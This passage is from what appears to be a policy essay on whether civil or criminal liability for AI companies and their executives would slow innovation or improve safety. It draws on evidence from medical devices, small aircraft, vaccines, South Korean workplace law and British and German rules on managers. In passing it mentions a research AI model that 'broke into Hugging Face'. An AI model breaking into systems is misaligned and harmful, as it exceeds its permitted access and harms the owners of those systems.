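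Finally, executives can leave before the company has to pay for the harm. Suppose half of the company's expected cost would come after our executive had sold her shares. If company liability affected her only through those shares, she would want the testing only if the company expected to pay for at least 80% of the harm, rather than 40%. Prosecutors could still charge her after she changed jobs, if they acted within the time limit. Personal liability therefore has its clearest advantage over company liability when the harm appears after the executive has sold her shares.

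## Did civil liability slow innovation in other industries?

In theory, lawsuits could either speed up or slow down the development of new products, so economists have studied industries with a long history of being sued. Most of the evidence comes from medical devices. Researchers usually count patents or applications to sell new products, and compare inventions whose legal risk changed with similar inventions whose risk did not. These studies can show how suing companies affects innovation, but none tests the threat of prosecution, so they can't show whether jailing managers would have a larger effect.

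### Manufacturers and doctors

Business groups had long argued that American product liability held innovation back. Viscusi and Moore (1993) tested the claim in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* by comparing large American manufacturers' liability costs with their research intensity (research and development spending relative to sales). At the average level of liability cost, liability raised research intensity by 15%. Companies with higher liability costs also introduced more new products, until costs became very high and the effect turned negative. Liability was more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies feared claims over defective designs.

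The comparison covers only the years 1980 to 1984 in Viscusi and Moore's sample, and it cannot show that liability caused the research. Insurers may charge more to companies that keep launching unfamiliar products, in which case the research raised the premiums.

By 2012, Viscusi had become more pessimistic about product liability. He argued that it often blocks inventions that would reduce accidents, because courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones. In one experiment, he asked state judges to choose a drug on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug would kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one.

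Such a bias would hurt AI companies, whose products are nearly all new. But Viscusi's conclusion is harsher than his data support, since the average company in the 1993 data was still in the range where research rose with liability. His better point is that extra research isn't always worthwhile, because a company may spend heavily on a safety feature that customers would not have paid for.

Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School have produced most of the later evidence. In their 2017 study of doctors, which they summarised for the free-market Cato Institute, they examined caps that some American states had put on the damages injured patients could win for pain and suffering. Using patents from 1985 to 2005, they found that the caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%.

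Doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely. When a cap on damages reduces that fear, they buy fewer, and inventors have less reason to develop them. This would explain why the effect was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry and optics, where they seldom do. It would also explain why patenting of non-medical measuring instruments did not change.

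States choose when to pass caps on damages, so something else about those states could have affected patenting. Galasso and Luo found that many of the inventors were practising doctors, who responded to the risks in their own hospitals. This could explain why a state's law would affect inventors in that state even though companies sell devices across the country.

In this study, the people who used the devices were liable, not the makers. The nearest equivalent in AI is a hospital or bank that is liable for the mistakes of a model it uses. That hospital or bank has a reason to pay more for a reliable model, or for software that checks the model's answers, so liability could increase research on both.

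### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later, they began to see implants break apart and patients lose bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing a large number of lawsuits.

Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that supplied Vitek with a polymer, because DuPont could afford to pay. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from supplying it. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) report that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

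For about 30 years, large chemical companies had sold materials to implant makers with a warning that the makers were responsible for testing the finished device. Courts generally accepted that a supplier of sound raw material was not liable for someone else's bad design. After Vitek's collapse and a wave of suits over silicone breast implants, suppliers no longer thought this protection was enough. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993, DuPont told its customers by letter that it would do the same within about a year. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Suppliers lost very little revenue by leaving, since their polymer sales to implant makers were 0.005% of the size of their sales to other markets.

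Losing these suppliers affected companies unconnected to Vitek that made pacemakers, heart valves and artificial hips. Some told Congress that they had no other source for a material they needed. Others stockpiled what they could get or spent research money on finding substitutes.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation with difference-in-differences, comparing the change in patenting for implants with the change for other medical devices, which served as the unaffected group. They sorted 46,645 medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical classes and excluded jaw and breast implants, where the failures themselves could have discouraged inventors. From 1990, the average implant class produced about one patent a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 implied by the trend in other devices. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half on the preferred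 estimate.

Hospital records show no significant drop in implant operations, which counts against the idea that implant patenting fell because patients lost trust in implants. Galasso and Luo also tested whether it fell because implant makers feared being sued themselves. They compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by American companies fell significantly more, which suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the whole decline. The six largest patent holders cut their patenting by only about 18%, perhaps because they could afford to insure their suppliers.

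But patenting began to fall in 1990, two years before Dow withdrew and three before DuPont's letter. Inventors may have seen the shortage coming, but some of the early decline probably had another cause.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets a supplier of raw materials or components leave a lawsuit early if it did not help design or make the implant and its material was not defective. Implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices four or five years later. Galasso and Luo do not claim to have shown that the Act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover suppliers' legal costs. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the earlier drop, which suggests that some inventions were lost for good. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost at $4.1 billion a year or more,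 though this does not fully count the injuries that the missing devices might have caused.

DuPont left the market because winning in court was so expensive, even though the law already favoured the company. A legal defence may therefore do little to keep a company in a risky market if establishing it takes years in court.

### Is an AI developer like DuPont?

The 2019 draft of the implant study named AI as a field where the same thing could happen. The final version appeared in 2022, still before AI companies faced lawsuits over chatbots. The danger is greatest when a large company sells a general-purpose input to many small ones, the harm is hard to predict, and the small companies would go bankrupt if something went wrong, because victims would then sue the supplier.

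Much of this applies to a company that sells access to a model. It has thousands of business customers, many of them start-ups, and it cannot study every product they build. After the Garcia ruling, it could still face claims as the maker of a component.

Suppose a start-up pays a developer $50,000 a year for a model that advises patients on medication. If the developer risks a $10 million verdict, it can expect to lose money on this customer once the yearly chance of that verdict exceeds 0.5%, even before legal fees. The developer could raise its price, require the start-up to carry insurance or refuse the business. Refusing is the simplest option if health advice is a small part of its sales.

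But a model is a much larger part of an AI product than five cents' worth of polymer is of a jaw implant. Vitek chose the shape of its implant and how to use the polymer. If a medication app recommends a fatal dose, the mistake may come from the model itself, and the developer may be the only company able to correct it. Liability then falls on a company that can reduce the risk, which DuPont could hardly do. An AI version of the 1998 Act would also protect developers less than the original protected chemical companies, because a court could regard the model as a defective component.

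Developers can also watch their customers more closely than polymer suppliers could, since those suppliers often sold through wholesalers and did not know where their material would end up. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check how a customer uses it and block a dangerous app while serving others in the same field. Developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download are closer to DuPont's position, because they cannot track the model or take it back.

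Suppliers' withdrawal might also do less damage to innovation in AI than it did in implants. A start-up that one developer refuses can go to a competitor or run a downloadable model, while a heart-valve maker that lost its supplier could spend years proving a new material was safe in the body. However, people harmed by the start-up's app might be worse off if it used a model whose maker was abroad or had no money.

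Galasso and Luo found no drop in patents for the polymers used in implants, either at DuPont or across the chemical industry, because those polymers still had many other buyers. An AI developer that stopped serving medical apps would likewise have strong reason to keep improving a model that it sold to other customers. Liability would affect the products built on the model much sooner than the research behind it.

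### Seven years in court

AI companies are more like implant makers than suppliers, because most suits against them concern products they sell under their own names. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; published in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026) studied that situation by following 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, in which federal courts group many similar suits before one judge. Patients filed more than 215,000 cases against these companies, over 28 of the 2,089 device categories in the data.

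Before and after litigation, a company had about a 37% chance each year of applying to the FDA to sell a new product in an affected category. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The median litigation lasted about seven years, and new applications recovered starting around the second year after litigation ended.

The drop in launches came quickly and lasted as long as the suits did. If companies had only needed time to develop something safer, launches should have started to recover during the longer suits. Industry insiders instead attributed the drop to companies' fear that a plaintiff could use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence as proof of a defect, but California's courts admit it in strict liability cases. Most of the suits against OpenAI are pending there, so a chatbot company that adds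 a safeguard after a death could be giving the plaintiffs evidence that its product was defective.

Competitors in the same category also launched fewer products, though their decline was about half as large. The suits did not reduce launches in other categories, even closely related ones. If anything, the companies patented more, and a larger share of their patents dealt with safety.

Devices introduced during and after the litigation also had fewer reports of death and injury, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many people used each device. A device that doctors used less often, or only on healthier patients, would also have looked safer.

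Bad products create a problem for the main result too. A company with a failing device may attract lawsuits and, quite separately, have trouble developing a replacement. The 40% drop survived adjustments for reported injuries and product recalls, although it halved when the comparison allowed for changes within very narrow areas of technology. Galasso and Luo also used two accidents of regulation:

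- Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report problems to a database that it did not publish. Reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely, while reports in the hidden one did not.
- In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not bring most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Litigation over those devices fell compared with other high-risk devices.

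In both cases, the change in litigation had little to do with how good a company's next product was. Both comparisons again found that lawsuits reduced launches, and by more than in the main estimate.

Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability does not substantially discourage investment in innovation. That seems right for large companies with many products, the only kind in this study. A start-up with a single product cannot move its engineers to another division while it waits for a verdict. A seven-year delay would also matter much more in AI than in medical devices. The same rule about redesigns could do more harm to a product that its maker would otherwise update every few weeks.

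### Small aircraft

Supporters of limits on lawsuits often point to small aircraft. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA*, a law student's largely favourable history of the reform, reports that their liability costs rose from $24 million a year to more than $200 million over much the same period. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. Beech reviewed 203 crashes and found that investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture, but it had spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

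Aircraft last for decades, and a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over anything it had ever built. One claim against Cessna involved a 47-year-old aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the makers of small aircraft and their parts after 18 years, with a new 18-year period for each replacement part.

Sales partly recovered. Cessna opened a new factory in 1996, and industry shipments reached 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. The report it covers, the General Accounting Office's *General Aviation* (2001), describes a decline before the Act and a reversal after it. The GAO called the Act the most significant contributor to the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and the growing popularity of shared ownership. Shipments fell to 2,634 in 2001, according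 to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Pilot Briefing* (2002).

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute the whole collapse to liability. They calculate that manufacturers' liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986 and that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older aircraft, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

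Liability alone is unlikely to account for the 90%. Shipments had already fallen below 3,000 by 1983, after a deep recession and very high interest rates. Manufacturers had also built too many aircraft in the late 1970s, and Cessna and Beech were making good money from business jets. If lawsuits had caused nearly all of the decline, limiting them should have restored shipments to more than a sixth of their 1978 peak. But the Act still allowed claims over newer aircraft, so it did not fully test the effect of removing liability.

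Manufacturers said that liability added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of each new aircraft. This figure partly reflects the fall in sales. A $200 million bill spread over 18,000 aircraft is about $11,000 each, but spread over 928 it is more than $215,000 each. Claims on old aircraft could also take money from new designs, but Cessna had to pay them whether or not it built new aircraft. It still spent about $25 million a year on lawsuits after it stopped production.

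Prices after 1994 do not support the manufacturers' figure very well either. Adjusted for inflation, a Cessna 172 cost only about $3,000 less in 1997 than in 1986, and the average price of a small aircraft rose between 1994 and 2001. The manufacturers' association did not know how much liability added to the price when General Aviation News asked it for *The bottom line* (2005).

There is even less evidence about innovation. Cessna brought back its old models with fuel injection and better seats and instruments. Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA* points to two manufacturers, Cirrus and Lancair, that were not producing aircraft in the early 1990s. Although it still faced 18 years of liability, Cirrus tried something new by fitting its aircraft with a parachute that could lower the whole plane to the ground.

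The Act seems to have made pilots more careful. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) relied on the fact that an aircraft lost its liability protection at age 18, long after its maker could have changed the design. Owners of aircraft past that age flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reported an estimate accompanying the published version (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%. This evidence covers pilots, who can do a great deal to prevent a crash, but not whether manufacturers designed their next aircraft less carefully. It would apply poorly to AI users who cannot see how a model fails, or to victims who never used it.

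Claims over old products should be less of a problem for AI companies than they were for Cessna, at least when a company runs its models on its own servers. Such a company can switch off an old model, whereas Cessna could not recall every aircraft it had sold since the 1940s. A developer that publishes its weights has the same problem as Cessna, because it cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

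### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents brought many lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they believed had caused brain damage. Later research found little evidence for this. By the end of 1984, two of the three main American suppliers had stopped selling the vaccine, and the government advised doctors to postpone booster doses because of a shortage. A dose cost doctors well under a dollar in 1982 and $11.40 in 1986. Lederle, the largest remaining maker, attributed $8 of that price to liability.

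Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families apply first to a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The Act also limits lawsuits against manufacturers, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that it bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

Clinical trials of new vaccines increased afterwards, but the best-known figure does not isolate the effect of liability. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with 2.5 times as many trials of new ones. One policy was protection from lawsuits. The others were a recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine and a decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover flu vaccines. Both gave manufacturers more customers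 without changing their liability.

Companies also kept leaving the vaccine business after 1986, so lawsuits cannot have been their only problem. Governments buy a large share of childhood vaccines and push for low prices, and many vaccines earn less than a drug that patients take every day.

The history of the whooping-cough vaccine can be used to argue both for and against limiting liability. Japan introduced a version with fewer side effects in 1981. American regulators approved one for booster doses in 1991 and for infants in 1996, after Congress had removed most of the legal threat. Supporters of the Act can argue that companies invested in a better vaccine once they could predict their costs. Critics can reply that full liability would have given companies a stronger reason to replace the old vaccine sooner. The dates are consistent with both arguments, and the United States had no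 second market with full liability for comparison.

The shortage is better evidence, because manufacturers stopped selling a vaccine that saved many lives. Most of its benefit went to children and the people they would otherwise have infected. Liability can therefore remove a product that does far more good than harm. AI companies could make the same argument about a model that helps doctors or speeds up drug research, but it would be less persuasive for a companion chatbot, whose benefits go mostly to its users.

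### When companies leave, wait or change course

A company is most likely to abandon a product when possible claims are large compared with its earnings from that product and it has other business to rely on. DuPont, the vaccine makers and Cessna were all in that position. An AI developer is in the same position with narrow, risky uses such as advice on medication or companions for children. General chatbots and coding agents bring in most of the money, so a developer would probably defend those in court and keep selling them.

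The length of a lawsuit may affect how long a company delays its next product more than the size of the damages does. Device makers delayed new products until their cases ended, including cases they won. Faster trials and early dismissal of weak claims could shorten the delay without reducing what a careless company pays. A nationwide rule against using a new safeguard as proof that the old product was defective could do the same.

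Liability improves products when a company can build something safer and somebody has a reason to pay for it. Surgeons had that reason because patients could sue them, and hospitals and banks have it when they are liable for their AI systems' mistakes. The research model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers to pay for a safer version, so the incentive had to come from OpenAI's own liability.

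The main reason for caution is that the lawsuits in these studies mostly threatened a small part of a large company's business. DuPont could keep inventing polymers because it hardly needed the implant market. If courts made AI developers pay heavily for harm their agents caused in any use, that liability would threaten the revenue that funds the next model. The closest evidence on liability that heavy is Viscusi and Moore's finding that very high liability costs reduced innovation, which is based on a few years of data on manufacturers in the early 1980s.

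## Does personal liability change what executives do?

Criminologists have spent decades studying how to prevent corporate crime, but few have isolated the effect of threatening a manager personally. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that averaged 80 estimates from 58 studies. It sorted legal measures into new laws, punitive sanctions (such as fines and prosecutions), regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Of the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and only in some kinds of study. Combinations reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

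*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues), reports more of the numbers. The table shows the average correlation between a legal measure and lower offending. Zero means no link, one means a perfect link, and "significant" means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

| Measure | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
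|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.03, from 11 estimates | 0.08, from 10 estimates |
| Regulatory policy | 0.10, from 2 estimates (significant) | −0.06, from 18 estimates |
| Several measures together | 0.10, from 5 estimates (significant) | 0.11, from 6 estimates (significant) |

Even the significant correlations are small. A correlation of 0.11 explains little more than 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The negative figure for regulation would mean that stricter regulation goes with more offending, perhaps because inspectors visit companies they already suspect. Studies that compared groups of companies instead of calculating correlations found that regulation reduced offending considerably.

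The underlying studies are weak. Many used data on companies from a single point in time, so they could not show whether the punishment came before the change in behaviour. Some measured only what people said they would do in an imaginary situation. Studies without experiments or statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, which is a bad sign because a real effect should hold up under better methods. Nearly half of the estimates concerned environmental crimes, and fewer than 1% concerned consumer safety.

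In their review, Simpson and colleagues group fines on companies with the prosecution of individuals as punitive sanctions, so the averages cannot isolate the effect of prison. They found tentative evidence that punishing companies deters financial crime better than punishing individuals does, but it rests on a handful of studies of different people and offences. The review therefore provides little evidence either way on whether jailing executives would work.

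### South Korea's law

South Korea has tried criminal liability for top managers through its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which took effect in January 2022. The Act requires the person in overall charge of a business to set up a safety system, give it enough staff and money, and prevent accidents from recurring. If a worker dies because that person failed to do this, a court can imprison them for at least a year, fine them up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), or do both.

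The Act penalizes companies as well as executives, so its effects can't be attributed to personal liability alone. A court can fine the company up to 5 billion won over a death, and victims can claim up to five times their losses if the violation was intentional or grossly negligent. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees had until January 2024 to prepare, and those with fewer than five are exempt from the workplace rules.

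A separate chapter covers members of the public killed by defective products. It defines a product as movable property, so a robot would fit that definition more easily than a chatbot.

#### Deaths at work

Fatal workplace accidents in South Korea were becoming rarer long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the rate fell from 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. Between 2017 and 2021, it fell by about 4.5% a year.

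The decline did not speed up when the Act began. Deaths in the first nine months of the year fell from 510 in 2022 to 457 in 2025, just under 4% a year, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). The two series count deaths differently, so this comparison is rough. Full-year deaths fell by 7.1% in 2023, but the government declined to credit the Act, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported.

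Park, Woo and Lee published a difference-in-differences study in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* that used the Act's delayed start for small businesses to compare covered and uncovered enterprises from 2017 to 2023. They found no significant nationwide reduction in injuries or deaths, but rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction.

That study could have missed a real but modest effect. Workplaces with 50 or more employees had about 182 deaths in the first nine months of 2025. A count that size can easily vary by 13 in either direction by chance, so a 10% reduction would be hard to detect after two years. Small businesses also knew that the Act would soon apply to them, and some may have prepared early, which would make the comparison understate the Act's effect.

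The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, found a significant fall in deaths only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees (Asia Economy's *Director Lee*). This weakens the case for the Act, because it did not apply to most of those workplaces for its first two years.

Then, in the first nine months of 2026, deaths dropped by a fifth to 366. The labour ministry credited stricter inspections and greater efforts by employers. Stricter inspections fit the details, since deaths from falls accounted for about 75 of the total reduction of 91, and inspectors can easily see hazards such as missing guardrails. But about 60 of the 91 were in construction, and the figures do not adjust for the amount of building under way. A slump in construction would also reduce deaths from falls. The Act had been in force for four years by then, so it is unlikely to explain such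 a sudden improvement on its own.

#### Very few executives go to prison

South Korean courts convicted the defendants in all of the first 22 cases they decided under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, but sent chief executives to prison in only three, according to Asia Economy's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. By August 2025 the acquittal rate had risen to 10.7%, about three times the rate for ordinary crimes. Of 1,252 cases, 917 were still unresolved. The average fine was 72.8 million won (about $50,000).

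Of the 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one received an immediate prison sentence and 36 received suspended ones, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026).

A ruling this February shows why it is hard to convict the people at the very top. A quarry run by Sampyo Industries collapsed two days after the Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect. Prosecutors charged the chairman, Jeong Dowon, alleging that he had approved a dangerous method of digging to increase output. Sampyo had a separate chief executive with his own safety staff and budget, and the judge acquitted Jeong after finding no proof that he had made the safety decisions in the chief executive's place (Asia Economy's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*). Under the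 American rule used to convict the supermarket president John Park, Jeong's power to stop the digging might have been enough to convict him.

In the second case, 23 people died in a fire at Aricell, a maker of lithium batteries. The trial court sentenced its chief executive, Park Soonkwan, to 15 years in prison, and in April an appeal court reduced this to four. The safety rules required emergency exits in buildings where people worked with hazardous materials, but did not expressly require them on floors where nobody did such work. The appeal court would not punish him for breaching a duty that the rules did not state. Prosecutors have appealed both rulings.

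In the Aricell ruling, a gap in the rules on fire exits affected a prison sentence, even though fire exits are among the oldest subjects of safety law. Rules on how to contain an AI agent are far less detailed. A prosecutor who had to prove that an executive broke a specific duty would have little basis for a case until a regulator wrote such a duty into the rules.

Prosecutors still seek long prison sentences. In September they asked for five years for the former chief executive of SeAH Besteel, a steelmaker where five workers had died at one site since the Act took effect (김, 2026, *중대재해법 이후 ‘5명 사망’… 검찰, 세아베스틸 전 대표에 징역 5년 구형*). They also asked for three years for the former plant manager and a fine of 550 million won for the company.

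#### More safety staff, and more paperwork

Companies reacted before any court had convicted anyone. *Companies Busy 'Expanding Safety Organizations' Ahead of Serious Accident Punishment Act Enforcement* (Choi and Hwang) reports that two months before the Act took effect, Dongkuk Steel had increased its safety staff by 40% and Hyundai Heavy Industries by 20%. Builders and steelmakers also set up safety teams that reported directly to the chief executive.

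민주노동연구원 (2025), a union federation's research institute, did case studies of five workplaces and found that managers had become much more concerned about safety and had given it more staff and money. It also surveyed 365 safety practitioners. About 44% of labour respondents and a similar share of management respondents thought the Act had improved safety management, and fewer than 17% of either group disagreed. The federation had campaigned for such a law, so the management answers are more persuasive.

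But the pace of work, which the institute considers an underlying cause of serious accidents, had barely changed. An AI company could similarly hire a larger safety team and give it a direct line to the chief executive, while keeping a launch date that leaves the team too little time to do its job.

Some of the new effort also went into protecting executives from liability. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported complaints from safety managers, a month after the Act began, that everyone was looking for ways to avoid responsibility after an accident. These are anecdotes from an anxious first few weeks, but the incentive is permanent because the Act punishes managers for failing to set up a safety system, and extensive documents describing one are useful in their legal defense.

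Game theory also gives a reason to expect disappointing results. In the model in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024), making executives more responsible does not guarantee fewer accidents. The result depends on how much control executives have over their workers. An AI executive controls the testing budget and the release date but has less control over what a model does once it is running, so personal liability should affect the budget and schedule more reliably than the model's behaviour.

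The Korean figures fit the worked example of an AI executive well. She approved extra testing once her chance of conviction and prison if harm occurred reached 4%, but she abandoned a profitable release only when that chance exceeded 76%. In South Korea, immediate prison followed about 14% of the first rulings and under 3% of the convictions that became final in early 2026, and many deaths never lead to a conviction. A threat that weak might be enough to make companies spend more on safety, especially since a suspended sentence is unpleasant in itself, but it would not be enough to make them give up profitable work.

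#### What the Act may have cost

Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo looked at whether the Act had hurt companies' ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance performance. After the Act, scores fell significantly in industries where serious accidents are more likely, especially for environmental and social performance. The researchers think spending on compliance displaced longer-term investment, according to Asia Economy's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*.

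This is indirect evidence at best. The study measured social scores, not investment, and a company's score may fall simply because prosecutors are investigating its managers over a death. The study also didn't measure research or new products, so it can't show whether the Act slowed innovation.

On 1 October 2026, South Korea's parliament passed heavier penalties for companies that violate safety rules. If an employer's violations kill three or more workers within a year, the government can now fine it up to 5% of its operating profit, according to 김 (2026), in *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*. The law sets a separate basis for fining companies without a profit, which any country copying it for AI would also need. The government can also ask for a repeat offender's business registration to be cancelled, and people who report violations can earn rewards. Opponents warned that the law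 could bankrupt companies and destroy jobs.

Lawmakers evidently did not think that threatening executives with prosecution had been enough. They kept the older Act, though, so South Korea now combines inspections, company penalties and personal prosecution. That kind of combination did best in the meta-analysis, but it will make it harder to tell which measures work.

### Named managers in British banks

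Britain took a milder approach to its bankers with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this requirement, and Parliament removed it in May 2016. A related law allows up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, but prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

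The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, published an evaluation of it in 2020. About 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was improving people's behaviour. But firms had a reason to answer their regulator favourably, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. New capital rules and large fines for past misconduct could also have changed how British banks behaved. The evaluation shows that bankers noticed the regime and probably changed how they documented decisions, but it does not show that they caused less harm.

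One of the regime's few cases resembles the release of an AI system before it is ready. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that was not ready, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a key supplier was prepared.

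His fine was about 0.2% of the bank's and came five years after the failure. A fine that small would hardly deter an AI executive. The written statement of responsibilities may be more useful, because it establishes in advance who is responsible, a point the Sampyo chairman successfully disputed in court. If an AI company had to name the person responsible for containing its agents, it could not claim after a break-in that nobody had been responsible.

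### When shareholders sue managers

The best-measured effects of personal liability come from civil law. The studies from Nevada, other American states and Germany all concern claims for money, usually over harm to the company or its shareholders, and none of the legal changes they examine exposed managers to prison.

#### Less liability, more patents

In 2001 Nevada changed its corporate law to make directors and officers liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. The state needed money and hoped to attract companies that would pay to incorporate there. Companies already incorporated in Nevada had almost no time to anticipate the change, because legislators first discussed it on 22 May and the governor signed it on 15 June. Legal scholars do not think these companies lobbied for it.

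Guan, Zhang, Zheng and Zou used the law as a natural experiment, comparing these Nevada companies with similar ones incorporated elsewhere. The Nevada companies later obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often, according to Zhang's summary in *Managerial Liability and Corporate Innovation*. The effect was stronger in innovative industries and at companies with a higher risk of being sued.

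*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) found something similar across many more companies. It studied derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues managers on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, which require the shareholder to first ask the board to act. Board members rarely agree to sue themselves, so these laws stop many cases.

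After a state passed such a law, companies incorporated there spent more on research, patented more in fields that were new to them, and produced more patents that other inventors cited heavily. The effect was stronger in industries with volatile share prices, where managers have more reason to fear a suit. The results did not support the opposite possibility that Lin and colleagues had considered, that managers would become lazy once shareholders could no longer threaten them.

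Research often fails, a failure can lower the share price, and a lower share price attracts lawsuits. A manager who wants to avoid being sued can therefore choose safer projects. The loss of riskier research could be large in a field like AI, where a laboratory may try many ideas before one works.

#### Fewer recalls

The same universal demand laws seem to have made companies slower to recall dangerous products. Companies incorporated in states with these laws were about 30% less likely to announce a recall, and waited about 50% longer before announcing one, according to *Sue me, if you can*, Jotup's summary of the research. Safer products could explain why there were fewer recalls, but not why companies waited longer to announce them.

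Lin and colleagues mention a derivative suit that a Tesla shareholder brought against the company's managers, including Elon Musk, after several Model S cars caught fire in 2013 and the share price fell. The threat of such a suit gives managers a reason to deal with battery fires quickly, but also a reason not to try an unfamiliar battery.

Protecting managers therefore appears to have both increased ambitious research and reduced attention to safety. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of a recall is withdrawing a model or switching off a feature. If the American results applied here, managers who could be sued personally would do this sooner, but would also approve fewer unusual research projects.

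#### A bill that German managers had to share

Most large companies buy directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers their managers against civil claims. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Germany began requiring these policies to make board members pay at least 10% of any loss themselves, up to a yearly limit of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. That limit equals roughly three years of after-tax fixed pay.

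In *Is Skin in the Game a Game Changer?*, Lin, Officer and colleagues compared affected companies with uninsured German companies and with companies in neighbouring countries. Affected companies became about 13% more valuable relative to the others. Their share prices also became less volatile, which the researchers interpret as managers taking fewer risks. Managers' pay did not rise significantly to compensate them.

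A 13% gain seems too large for a rule that would cost most managers nothing in most years. German companies were also recovering from the financial crisis at the time, and those with insurance may have recovered differently from those without. It is easier to believe that there was some gain, because share prices also rose when the rule was first announced. The study did not measure patents or accidents, so it cannot show whether managers avoided needless risks or cut back on useful research.

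The German and American results can both be right. German managers started with almost complete protection, so making them pay something could have discouraged careless decisions without deterring sensible ones. American managers may have been too afraid of shareholders' lawyers. If so, a moderate level of personal liability would work best, but the studies do not show what that level is for an AI company.

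### From lawsuits to prison

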